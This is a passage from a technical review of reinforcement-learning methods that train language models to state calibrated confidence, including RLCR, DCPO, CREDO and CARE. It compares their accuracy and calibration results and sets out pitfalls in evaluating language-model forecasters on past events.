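Damani and colleagues found that RLCR, the combined reward with w = 1, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Ma and colleagues found a drop of almost four points in mathematics. Five other teams trained models with both rewards: Fan and colleagues; He and colleagues; Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*; Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*; and Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*.

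| Study | Model and task | Accuracy-only | RLCR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | −0.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | −3.9 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% | −2.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B, code | 58.1% | 55.3% | −2.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | +1.2 |
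| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | −2.0 |
| | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | −0.6 |
| | Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | −7.4 |
| Rodriguez and Rohrbach | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 70.3% | 73.1% | +2.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 87.7% | 86.1% | −1.6 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, eight benchmarks | 58.2% | 57.4% | −0.8 |
| | Qwen3-30B, eight benchmarks | 64.0% | 64.2% | +0.3 |

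RLCR lost accuracy in ten of the thirteen comparisons, but in eight of those ten the loss was below three points. The setup seems to matter as much as the reward. Fan et al. and Wang et al. both trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR problems, yet RLCR lost accuracy in one study and gained it in the other. Every group except Damani et al. was also using RLCR as a baseline for its own method, and so had less reason to tune it carefully.

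Part of the accuracy loss that Ma and colleagues found may come simply from requiring the model to state a confidence. Their accuracy-only model scored 60.4% when it only had to answer, but 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence. RLCR was more accurate than the accuracy-only model in this second setting on three of the five benchmarks, and less accurate on AIME 2024 and 2025, which have only 30 problems each.

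The accuracy loss may also be limited to the kind of question used in training. On six tasks outside mathematics, RLCR was more accurate than accuracy-only training for two of Lee and Lee's three models.

### Separate rewards within one response

A shared reward can discourage correct reasoning when the stated confidence is badly chosen. Suppose six of eight responses are right at 90% confidence, one is right at 20%, and one is wrong at 90%. Under RLCR, the first six earn 0.99 each, the seventh earns 0.36, and the eighth earns −0.81, for an average of 0.69. The right answer at 20% falls below the average, so training makes both its reasoning and its stated confidence less likely.

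Decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), the method of Ma and colleagues, avoids this in four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence.
2. The scoring program gives the text before the marker the accuracy-only reward, c, and gives the confidence a reward of its own.
3. The algorithm computes two advantages for each response, comparing answers with answers and confidences with confidences.
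4. A gradient mask applies the first advantage only to the tokens before the marker and the second only to those after it.

The confidence reward is −|q − t|, where q is the stated confidence and t is a target halfway between the response's correctness c (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the group's success rate. If seven of eight responses are right, the target is 0.94 for a right answer and 0.44 for the wrong one. The success rate varies less than the correctness of a single response, so averaging the two makes the target less noisy while still setting it higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

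The success rate is less useful in forecasting. If all eight responses name the same candidate, the rate is either 0 or 1, depending on one event. On yes-or-no questions, every response has the same c, so the success rate adds no information beyond c.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with eight responses per problem. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy in mathematics, about the same as accuracy-only training and 4.3 points above RLCR. DCPO and RLCR both trained the model to write a confidence, so the prompt doesn't explain the gap between them. On MATH-500, both scored 90.2%. About 2.6 of the 4.3 points come from the sixty AIME problems, where solving a few more raises accuracy a lot.

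Two other groups later tested DCPO. The table shows each method's accuracy and ECE, including unweighted averages over Ma and colleagues' three code benchmarks.

| Study and task | Accuracy-only: accuracy | RLCR: accuracy | DCPO: accuracy | RLCR: ECE | DCPO: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Ma and colleagues, code | 51.4% | 48.2% | 51.5% | 0.186 | 0.175 |
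| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% | 0.159 | 0.217 |
| Fan and colleagues, code | 58.1% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 0.075 | 0.153 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 0.145 | 0.122 |
| Wang and colleagues, general reasoning | 43.9% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.324 |

DCPO's accuracy was close to or above that of accuracy-only training in all six comparisons. Its advantage in calibration is much less certain, because RLCR had the lower ECE in three of the six, twice by a wide margin.

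Even with the mask, both signals update the same weights, because one network produces the reasoning and the confidence. When Ma and colleagues used c alone as the confidence target, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 58.7%, although the mask kept that target away from the reasoning tokens. Either the noisier confidence updates disturbed the shared weights or the two runs differed by chance. Without the separation, accuracy was 57.3% and ECE was 0.258.

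### The claimed gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model, meaning one whose average stated confidence on a question exceeds its average accuracy. The proof assumes that right responses tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones. It then takes the inner product of the gradient that raises accuracy and the gradient that reduces the calibration loss. If the inner product is negative, a small step towards one goal moves the model away from the other.

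They find that the inner product is −ℓ′·Cov(c, q), where ℓ′ is the rate at which the loss rises with M. It is negative because ℓ′ and the covariance are both positive. Intuitively, if a model could lower its average confidence only by giving its confident responses less often, it would also give fewer right answers.

But the calibration loss depends on A as well as M, and training changes both. The proof in the main text and the longer version in the appendix both differentiate only through M, as if accuracy stayed fixed.

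The following calculation is not in their paper. It uses squared error, (M − A)², and lets accuracy vary too. The inner product becomes

−2(M − A)(Cov(c, q) − Var(c)).

The variance of c is A(1 − A). The covariance is A(1 − A) times the difference between the model's average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. Since confidence lies between 0 and 1, this difference can't exceed 1, so the covariance can't exceed the variance. They are equal only if the model assigns 100% confidence to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one, in which case it isn't overconfident. The inner product is therefore positive for an overconfident model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so there is no conflict.

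Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and its average stated confidence is 95% when right and 87% when wrong. The original formula gives about −0.02, while the full one gives about +0.22. Raising accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, an effect much larger than the one in the original proof.

RLCR penalizes each response separately rather than comparing averages, but the conclusion is similar. At the same stated confidence q, a right answer receives 2q more reward than a wrong one. Under accuracy-only training the difference is 1, so the Brier term weakens the signal for correctness only when q is below 50%. Any weakening should therefore appear on hard questions, after the model has learned to state low confidence.

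This fits RLCR's losses on AIME only loosely, because dividing advantages by the standard deviation would cancel much of the effect. The stronger argument for separate signals, which doesn't depend on the proof, is that a poor confidence estimate made correct reasoning less likely in the group of eight.

### Absolute distance is not a proper score

Tan and colleagues object that a reward based on absolute difference is not proper. In DCPO, if six of eight responses are right, the target is 0.875 for those six and 0.375 for the other two. A model that can't tell them apart should state 0.75, but it minimizes its total distance from the eight targets by stating 0.875, because most of the responses are right. If only two are right, it minimizes the distance by stating 0.125, when it should state 0.25.

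The reward pushes confidence away from 50%, by up to 25 percentage points. Using squared distance would remove this bias, because it is smallest when confidence equals the average of the targets, here 75%. Ma and colleagues prove that decoupled training leads to honest confidence, but their theorem assumes a strictly proper score, which their own reward is not.

### Too few different confidence values

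Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence value only if the model sometimes writes it. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from three open models and found a stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of them. During RLCR training, Qwen3-8B continued to use only a few confidence values. Its accuracy on MinervaMath was 39.1% lower than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

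They explain this with a simplified model in which each possible confidence value has an adjustable score. If the model writes a value with probability π, the reward changes that value's score at the rate

π(u − ū),

where u is the value's expected Brier reward and ū is the average over all values. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 90% in 99 of 100 responses and 30% in the other one. The push towards 30% is only 0.0036. If the model used the two values equally often, it would be 0.09, about 25 times as strong.

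Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers replace its stated confidences with targets halfway between the question's success rate and c. Because 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, they select equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns the new confidences from all the responses but the reasoning only from the correct ones.

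Starting RLCR from this model lowered ECE in mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised accuracy from 65.3% to 67.2%. On general reasoning tasks, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182. ECE also fell for the other four reinforcement learning methods tested, including DCPO.

CalibSFT without reinforcement learning had an ECE of 0.142 in mathematics, about the same as ordinary RLCR. But its accuracy was only 58.5%, and on general reasoning its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The supervised stage therefore corrected the level of confidence better than it taught the model to tell right answers from wrong ones. It avoided the accuracy loss that Damani and colleagues saw on other subjects after their warm-up, perhaps because the model learned from its own right answers rather than from a larger model's text.

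Fan and colleagues go further and replace the written number. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is the probability of the first divided by the combined probability of both:

q = 1/(1 + exp(z_low − z_high)),

where the two z values are the tokens' scores. This number can take any value between 0 and 1 and doesn't vary through sampling. A model that writes 60% half the time and 80% half the time has the right average for an answer with p = 0.7, but the variation adds 0.01 to its expected Brier loss.

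CREDO also lets the algorithm differentiate the squared error (q − t)² directly, which gives the direction and size of the correction, whereas a written number provides only a score for the sampled value. The target t is the same as DCPO's. A separate reward still trains the answer, with more weight on responses whose outcome was far from the model's confidence.

The table compares mathematics results for Qwen3-8B from the same random seed.

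| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only, written confidence | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 | 0.179 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 | 0.181 |
| DCPO | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.846 | 0.195 |
| Accuracy-only with a separate confidence output | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 | 0.111 |
| CREDO's two tokens, trained only through the reward | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 | 0.252 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 | 0.088 |

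The two tokens alone did not improve calibration, so the direct correction is essential. The method in the fourth row leaves the answer reward unchanged and trains a small extra output to predict whether each answer is right. It achieved most of CREDO's improvement in calibration. CREDO's higher accuracy depends partly on the extra weight for surprising outcomes. Without that weight, accuracy was 72.1%.

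CREDO was also better calibrated than RLCR when models trained on code were tested on mathematics, with an average ECE over three runs of 0.117, compared with 0.170 for RLCR. However, users need access to token probabilities to read CREDO's confidence.

The mixed target also introduces a bias, which Fan and colleagues derive. With groups of eight, the best confidence to report is 56% of the answer's own probability of being right plus 44% of the average success rate on that question. An answer with a 90% chance of being right, on a question the model gets right half the time, should therefore get a confidence of about 73%. They accept this bias because the mixed target varies less, and the equal mixture gave the best Brier score of the settings they tried.

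### Overconfidence on unfamiliar questions

Lee and Lee address a different weakness. RLCR models remain overconfident on tasks unlike those used in training, and the reward doesn't consider whether the reasoning was sound. In their method, RL-ARC, the model states one confidence in its reasoning, r, and another in its answer, q. The reward subtracts a further penalty from RLCR's:

- k₁(q − r)² if the answer is right
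- k₂r² if the answer is wrong

The first penalty discourages high confidence in an answer when the model has little confidence in the reasoning behind it. The second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. No one labels the reasoning itself as right or wrong.

With both penalties, the reward is no longer proper for q. If k₁ and k₂ both equal k, the expected reward is highest at

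q = p/(1 + kp(1 − p)).

With k = 0.5, the model should report 44% confidence in an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, and 63% in one that has a 70% chance. This understatement may help on unfamiliar tasks, where models are usually overconfident, but it would distort the probabilities of a forecaster that was already calibrated.

When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics and tested on other tasks, RL-ARC gave a lower ECE than RLCR (0.16 versus 0.20) and higher accuracy (47.3% versus 46.0%). AUROC was 0.54 with both methods, so RL-ARC lowered the model's confidence without making it a better guide to which answers were correct. For Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC gave a lower ECE than RLCR (0.17 versus 0.22) and a slightly higher AUROC (0.69 versus 0.66).

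The understatement can't fully explain the improvement. With only the penalty for wrong answers, the best q is again p, because the model can avoid the penalty by always writing r = 0. Yet this version had the lowest ECE on other tasks (0.15). Training the model to write a low confidence in its reasoning may also lower its confidence in the answer, because the same weights produce both numbers.

### Deciding which answers to keep

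Users often need to know only which answers are safe to accept. Rodriguez and Rohrbach measure this with coverage at a given risk. Coverage at 5% risk is the largest share of answers that a user can accept, starting with the most confident, while keeping the error rate among accepted answers at or below 5%.

CARE calculates rewards across questions. It pools 384 answers to 12 questions, sorts them by confidence and finds the threshold that gives the most coverage at each of several risk levels. A right answer gains reward for being above the threshold and a wrong answer for being below it, and the reward grows with distance from the threshold. CARE also keeps the correctness reward and the Brier term, and adds bonuses for varied confidence values.

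In mathematics, CARE reached 42.4% coverage at 5% risk, compared with 0.8% for RLCR, and both methods had 73.1% accuracy. After training on HotpotQA, CARE raised coverage on other tasks from 12.3% to 23.6%.

The measure is very sensitive to ties, so RLCR's figure of 0.8% doesn't mean its confidences are almost useless. If a model states 90% for most of its answers and 6% of those are wrong, a user who accepts an error rate of up to 5% can't accept any of them. With the smaller model Gemma 4 E2B on HotpotQA, RLCR had zero coverage at 5% risk but 92.3% at 10%, while CARE had 58.2% and 93.6%. Much of CARE's advantage therefore comes from finer distinctions among confident answers. Even without the threshold rewards, the Brier term and the bonuses for variety gave 16.3% coverage at 5% risk in mathematics.

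Removing the Brier term from the full method had little effect on accuracy, which rose from 73.1% to 73.9%, or on coverage at 5% risk, which fell from 42.4% to 40.3%. But coverage at 1% risk fell from 18.2% to 3.0%. The term can therefore be left out for some uses, but perhaps not where errors do serious harm.

The Brier term is also worth keeping if users want probabilities rather than a ranking, for example to bet on them. For a fixed threshold τ, the expected threshold reward is proportional to 2p − 1 times a quantity that rises with q. The report that maximises this reward is therefore 100% when p is above one half and 0% when p is below. The Brier term and the bonuses both counteract this, but only the Brier term favours q = p.

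In He et al.'s method, the user states the required accuracy, T, in the prompt, and the model answers or abstains. The reward is the exam-style scoring described earlier, with a penalty of T/(1 − T) for a wrong answer. An earlier method with this reward failed because the model behaved the same way whatever the value of T.

They trace the failure to division by the standard deviation, which removes the effect of the penalty's size whenever a group contains only two different rewards. Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. The largest penalties then make training unstable, so RLEC multiplies all rewards by (1 − T)ᵇ and gradually raises b from 0 to 1. By the end, the penalty at T = 0.9 has fallen from 9 to 0.9 and the reward for a right answer from 1 to 0.1. Both shrink by the same factor, so the best decision stays the same.

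As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on 19% of questions to abstaining on 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

To compare RLEC with RLCR, the researchers accepted RLCR's answers only when its stated confidence reached T. "Shortfall" is how far accuracy fell below the target, averaged over ten targets. The score gives 1 − T for a right answer, −T for a wrong one, and 0 for an abstention.

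| Model | Shortfall: RLCR | Shortfall: RLEC | Score: RLCR | Score: RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.090 | 0.013 | 0.235 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.236 | 0.261 |

RLEC came closer to its targets at both model sizes, but the smaller model lost too many correct answers in the process. With the larger model, both methods missed their targets by an average of about 37 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified, which tests obscure facts.

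RLCR and RLEC are closely related. RLCR's reward is a weighted total of exam scores over all targets, so it trains for every target at once, while RLEC trains for one target per prompt. RLEC also makes refusing a separate action, which led to collapse in the experiments of Che and colleagues. RLEC avoided collapse here, although abstention fluctuated sharply with b kept at zero. To get a probability from RLEC, a user would have to ask the same question at many targets.

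### Several answers in one response

All these methods train the model to give a single answer, even when several are plausible. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to a list of K different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty over the list. When only one answer can be right, the format also requires the confidences to total at most 100%. This limit addresses the inconsistency that Damani and colleagues found when they asked a model separately for its confidence in each competing answer.

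The reward sums the credits but averages the penalties over the K answers, so each answer's correctness has a weight of w = K relative to its penalty. With three answers, w is 3, so a misstated confidence lowers the reward less, relative to the credit for a correct answer, than it does under ordinary RLCR.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical diagnosis, on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and on short programming tasks. They compared each list with a set of separate responses from an ordinary RLCR model.

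| Task | Right answers per set: RLCR | Multi-answer | Accuracy of one answer: RLCR | Multi-answer | Tokens per set: RLCR | Multi-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.77 | 55% | 43% | 1,378 | 510 |
| HotpotQA | 0.22 | 0.27 | 17% | 19% | 1,782 | 622 |
| Programming | 0.89 | 1.38 | 27% | 48% | 518 | 251 |

The lists contained more right answers, and they took fewer tokens because the model reasoned once instead of several times. But in diagnosis, the first answer on the list was right less often than a single RLCR answer. The reward gives the same credit for a right answer anywhere on the list, so it doesn't encourage the model to put its best candidate first.

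Puri and colleagues' method suits questions such as who will become prime minister, though they did not test it on forecasts. A forecaster that gave one candidate 40% could divide the other 60% among named rivals, whereas the score that Chandak and colleagues used treats everyone else as having no chance.

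## Testing whether a combined reward has worked

A combined reward can look successful when the model has only learned to skip hard questions or to report its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. To rule this out, an evaluator has to test several versions of the model (arms) on later events and compare them on several measures.

### The comparison, step by step

1. Start from one model and train three copies, using the accuracy-only reward, w = 1 and w = 2. The untrained model is the fourth arm. Give every copy the same questions, training steps and number of responses per question.
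2. Repeat each training run with at least three random seeds, which makes nine runs.
3. Choose checkpoints and settings on a separate validation set, and leave the test questions alone until everything else is fixed.
4. Test on events that happened after the model's original training data ended and after the last training question.
5. Ask every arm for an answer and a confidence, with the same prompt and sampling settings.
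6. Report accuracy, Brier score, ECE, AUROC and the share of non-answers together.
7. Calculate error bars by resampling whole questions.

The models being compared have to get the same prompt because the prompt affects their confidence, as it did when Damani and colleagues gave their accuracy-only model the RLCR prompt.

Models trained for the same number of steps may use different amounts of computing time, because one may write much longer responses than another, as in the scoring-rule comparison by Turtel and colleagues. If response lengths differ a lot, the evaluator can also compare the models at checkpoints where they have used the same number of tokens.

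Non-answers include refusals, "Unknown" and names that can't be right. Responses without a readable answer or probability are formatting failures and belong in a separate count. Searching for "Unknown" would miss impossible names given at 0%, so someone should also read a sample of the answers with very low confidence.

Turtel and colleagues computed confidence intervals with a paired bootstrap. They drew 965 questions at random from their 965 test questions, allowing repeats, and kept each model's five forecasts for every question drawn. They then calculated the difference in Brier score between the models. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval. Drawing individual forecasts instead would treat five responses to one question as five independent events. If the five were identical, the interval would be too narrow by a factor of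 √5, or about 2.2.

The reported interval for the improvement from the Brier reward implies a standard error of about 0.005. Detecting a difference of only 0.005 between two arms would take almost four times as many questions, assuming the same variation from question to question. For accuracy, the number of questions needed depends on how often exactly one arm is right. If that happens on 10% of the questions, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes about 440 questions.

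The bootstrap captures variation from the choice of questions but not differences between training runs, so the evaluator should also report the result for each seed. Forecast errors on questions about the same election or war tend to be correlated, so it is safer to resample those questions as one group.

The evaluator should decide before the test how large a drop in accuracy to accept. A reasonable rule would be that w = 2 has worked if, compared with the accuracy-only arm, its accuracy is at most one point lower, its Brier score and AUROC are better, and it gives no more non-answers.

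### Why no single number is enough

Suppose three models answer the same ten hard questions. Model A answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence every time. Model B gives a specific answer with 10% confidence every time and is right once. Model C gives the same answers as Model B, but with 60% confidence.

| Measure | A: "Unknown" at 0% | B: guesses at 10% | C: guesses at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 10% | 10% |
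| Non-answers | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| AUROC | undefined | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average reward at w = 1 (free-form Brier score) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.24 |
| Average reward at w = 2 | 0 | 0.11 | −0.14 |

A and B have the same ECE, and A has a better Brier score than B even though A never answers correctly. B and C have the same accuracy, even though C is badly overconfident. B has the best free-form Brier score, but it leads A by only 0.01.

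In a more realistic case, two models each answer 60 of 100 questions at 40% confidence and get 24 of them right. On the other 40 questions, one model says "Unknown" at 0%, while the other guesses at 5% and gets two right. Both have an ECE of zero.

| Measure | "Unknown" on 40 questions | Guesses on 40 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 26% |
| Brier score | 0.144 | 0.163 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.72 |
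| Free-form Brier score | 0.096 | 0.097 |

The model that guesses is more accurate but has a worse Brier score and AUROC. To see whether a higher AUROC comes from better ranking or from more non-answers, the evaluator can recalculate AUROC on only the questions where every arm named a real candidate. In this example, the recalculated AUROC is 0.50 for both models.

ECE can improve without any change in confidence, as in some of the accuracy-only runs. If a model always states 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, its ECE falls from 0.50 to 0.20. Reporting average confidence next to accuracy shows which of the two has changed.

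A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals and a separate question about whether each will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives five front-runners 10% each and the other 95 cardinals 0.5% each. One of the front-runners wins. The first forecaster has an ECE of zero, while the second has an ECE of about 0.01, because one front-runner in five won instead of one in ten. But the second has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099) and a better AUROC (0.98 against 0.50).

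Small test sets make this problem worse, because ECE is rarely zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. With 300 questions spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.06. A calibrated model that puts all its answers in one bin, at 30%, would have an ECE of only about 0.02. Models that use few different confidence values therefore tend to get a lower ECE. The evaluator can estimate the ECE expected from chance by simulating outcomes from the model's stated probabilities.

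The Brier score has a different weakness, which is that improvements on rare events barely affect it. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 scores better, at about 0.10. An evaluator who cares about rare events should therefore report scores on them separately.

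Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score. They treat accuracy only as a sanity check, but they are writing about yes-or-no questions. On open-ended questions, accuracy measures whether the model can find the answer, and no calibration measure can replace it. If users will accept only the most confident answers, the evaluator should add the coverage measure of Rodriguez and Rohrbach.

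### Converting between Brier scores

The same forecasts can have a Brier score of 0.09, −0.09 or 0.01, depending on the convention. The last column of the table gives model B's score under each one.

| Convention | Formula | Better | Uninformative forecast | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (q − c)² | lower | 0.25 (always 50%) | 0.09 |
| −1 to 0, used as a reward | −(q − c)² | higher | −0.25 (always 50%) | −0.09 |
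| −1 to 1, free-form | c − (q − c)² | higher | 0 (any answer at 0%) | 0.01 |
| 0 to 2, Brier's original | 2(q − c)² | lower | 0.50 (always 50%) | 0.18 |
| Brier Index, 0 to 100% | (1 − √average Brier score) × 100% | higher | 50% (always 50%) | 70% |

Changing the sign or halving the score converts between the 0-to-1, −1-to-0 and 0-to-2 scales. The free-form score needs one more figure, the model's accuracy:

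Brier score = accuracy − free-form score.

For example, Chandak and colleagues reported an accuracy of 19.3% and a free-form score of −0.009 for Qwen3-8B before training, so its ordinary Brier score was 0.202. After training on 20,000 open-ended questions, its accuracy was 22.4% and its free-form score was 0.086, which gives a Brier score of 0.138. If the model had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence, its Brier score would have been 0.156 before training and 0.174 afterwards. The model's confidence therefore scored worse than a constant before training, but afterwards it helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

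Training curves also can't be compared directly across values of w. The average reward at w = 2 is the free-form score plus the accuracy, so a w = 2 run will have higher rewards than a w = 1 run even if the two models are identical.

*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced the Brier Index. The index isn't a percentage of right answers, as model B's 70% shows. It suits only yes-or-no questions, since model A would get 100%. It is also a bad reward, because on a single question it depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which encourages exaggeration, as in DCPO. Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper, then corrected this in March 2026 after readers pointed out the error. The incentive to exaggerate almost disappears when the index is calculated from the average score on ten or more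 independent questions, so the index is safe for ranking models on a large test.

### Hazards of testing on past events

The most reliable test is to collect forecasts of events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes. This can take months, so most researchers use backtesting, in which the model forecasts past events and is supposed to use only information from before they happened. Later information can still leak in through the material the model reads or through its weights, as Xu and colleagues note.

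#### Leaks through retrieval

Search engines can restrict results by date, but pages change after publication and often carry the wrong date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was a page dated 14 January that mentioned the prize.

Search ranking can leak later information even when every page is old. A search for "jan 6" restricted to the years before 2020 returned pages about American politics, probably because the search engine's ranking had been shaped by the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Filtering out pages that contain obvious later information doesn't fix the ranking. A fixed archive, searched by simple word matching or with an embedding model from before the event, avoids both kinds of leak but may find less useful articles.

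#### Leaks through the model's own knowledge

A developer's stated cutoff date marks when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, but the model may still have some knowledge of later events. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 replied that it had no record of a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They caution that it might have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

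The release date is a firmer limit on what a model can know, provided its weights no longer change and nobody has added later news to its system prompt. Chandak and colleagues followed this rule and ended their training questions in April 2025, the month Qwen3 was released.

#### Leaks through the choice of questions

The fact that a question has been settled can reveal its answer. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If that question appears in a 2025 test of settled questions, the answer must be No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this problem. The remedy is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

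Questions written from news articles are also biased toward events that happened, because those are mostly what newspapers report. One such dataset includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. On yes-or-no questions from that dataset, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. An evaluator can look for such clues by running a simple classifier, or the model itself, on the question text alone. The answer can also appear in the question's wording, as it often did in OpenForecaster's training questions before filtering.

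These leaks don't necessarily cancel out when an evaluator compares two arms, since one of them may have learned to use the clues better.

#### Late reports

When a newspaper reports an event late, the forecasting model may be able to read earlier reports of the result. To limit this, Chandak and colleagues had the question-writing model propose a date, and used the earlier of that date and the article's. For a test set, an evaluator can go further by searching for the earliest report of each outcome and removing questions whose outcome was reported before the retrieval cutoff.

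#### Errors in grading and outcomes

Chandak and colleagues graded responses with Qwen3-4B in training and Llama-4-Scout in testing. The two graders agreed on about 97% of responses. Using a different grader for testing makes it less likely that a model scores well by exploiting quirks of the grader it was trained with.

A grader's small error rate matters more when right answers are rare. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time, and the grader accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. The measured accuracy will be 6.7%, a third too high. A grader will seldom accept "Unknown" by mistake, so these errors inflate the accuracy of an arm that guesses more than that of an arm that answers "Unknown". People should check a sample of the accepted answers without knowing which arm produced them, especially answers the model gave with low confidence.

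The recorded outcomes can be wrong too. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for questions that an earlier project settled by automated search. Such errors affect the logarithmic score most. If 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster who gives 99.9% to events that are certain to happen gets an average logarithmic penalty of 0.139, while one who gives them 98% gets 0.098. Their average Brier scores differ by only 0.0004.

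#### Skewed sources and lucky bets

In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of the benchmark's 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. About half of the Polymarket questions were about sports. A model can do well on such a test without being good at forecasting in general, so the evaluator should report results by source, topic, and how far ahead the event was.

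A single event can also determine the answers to many questions. In September 2024, a model that treated the result of the American presidential election as certain had roughly an even chance of doing very well on questions about 2025 politics. A calibrated model would have averaged over both results and had almost no chance of coming first. The winner among many models is therefore likely to be an overconfident one whose guess happened to be right. Testing on several periods, each with its own forecasting date, makes this less likely.

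### Where language-model forecasters now stand

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as expert human forecasters on standard questions about the near future. The cleanest evidence comes from a series of live Metaculus tournaments in which AI systems (bots) and ten professional forecasters (Pros) answer the same questions. The Pros' forecasts stay hidden so that bots can't copy them. Metaculus picks a team of ten bots using separate questions, so that bots aren't chosen for being lucky on the questions they share with the Pros.

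The team score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means they did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
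| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of one percent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

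ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions from prediction markets, Cassi's system ranked above them. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

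Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that such a comparison is extrapolated rather than head-to-head. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but the institute lists the same limitation. The Metaculus tournaments do not have this limitation, and they also ended close to a tie.

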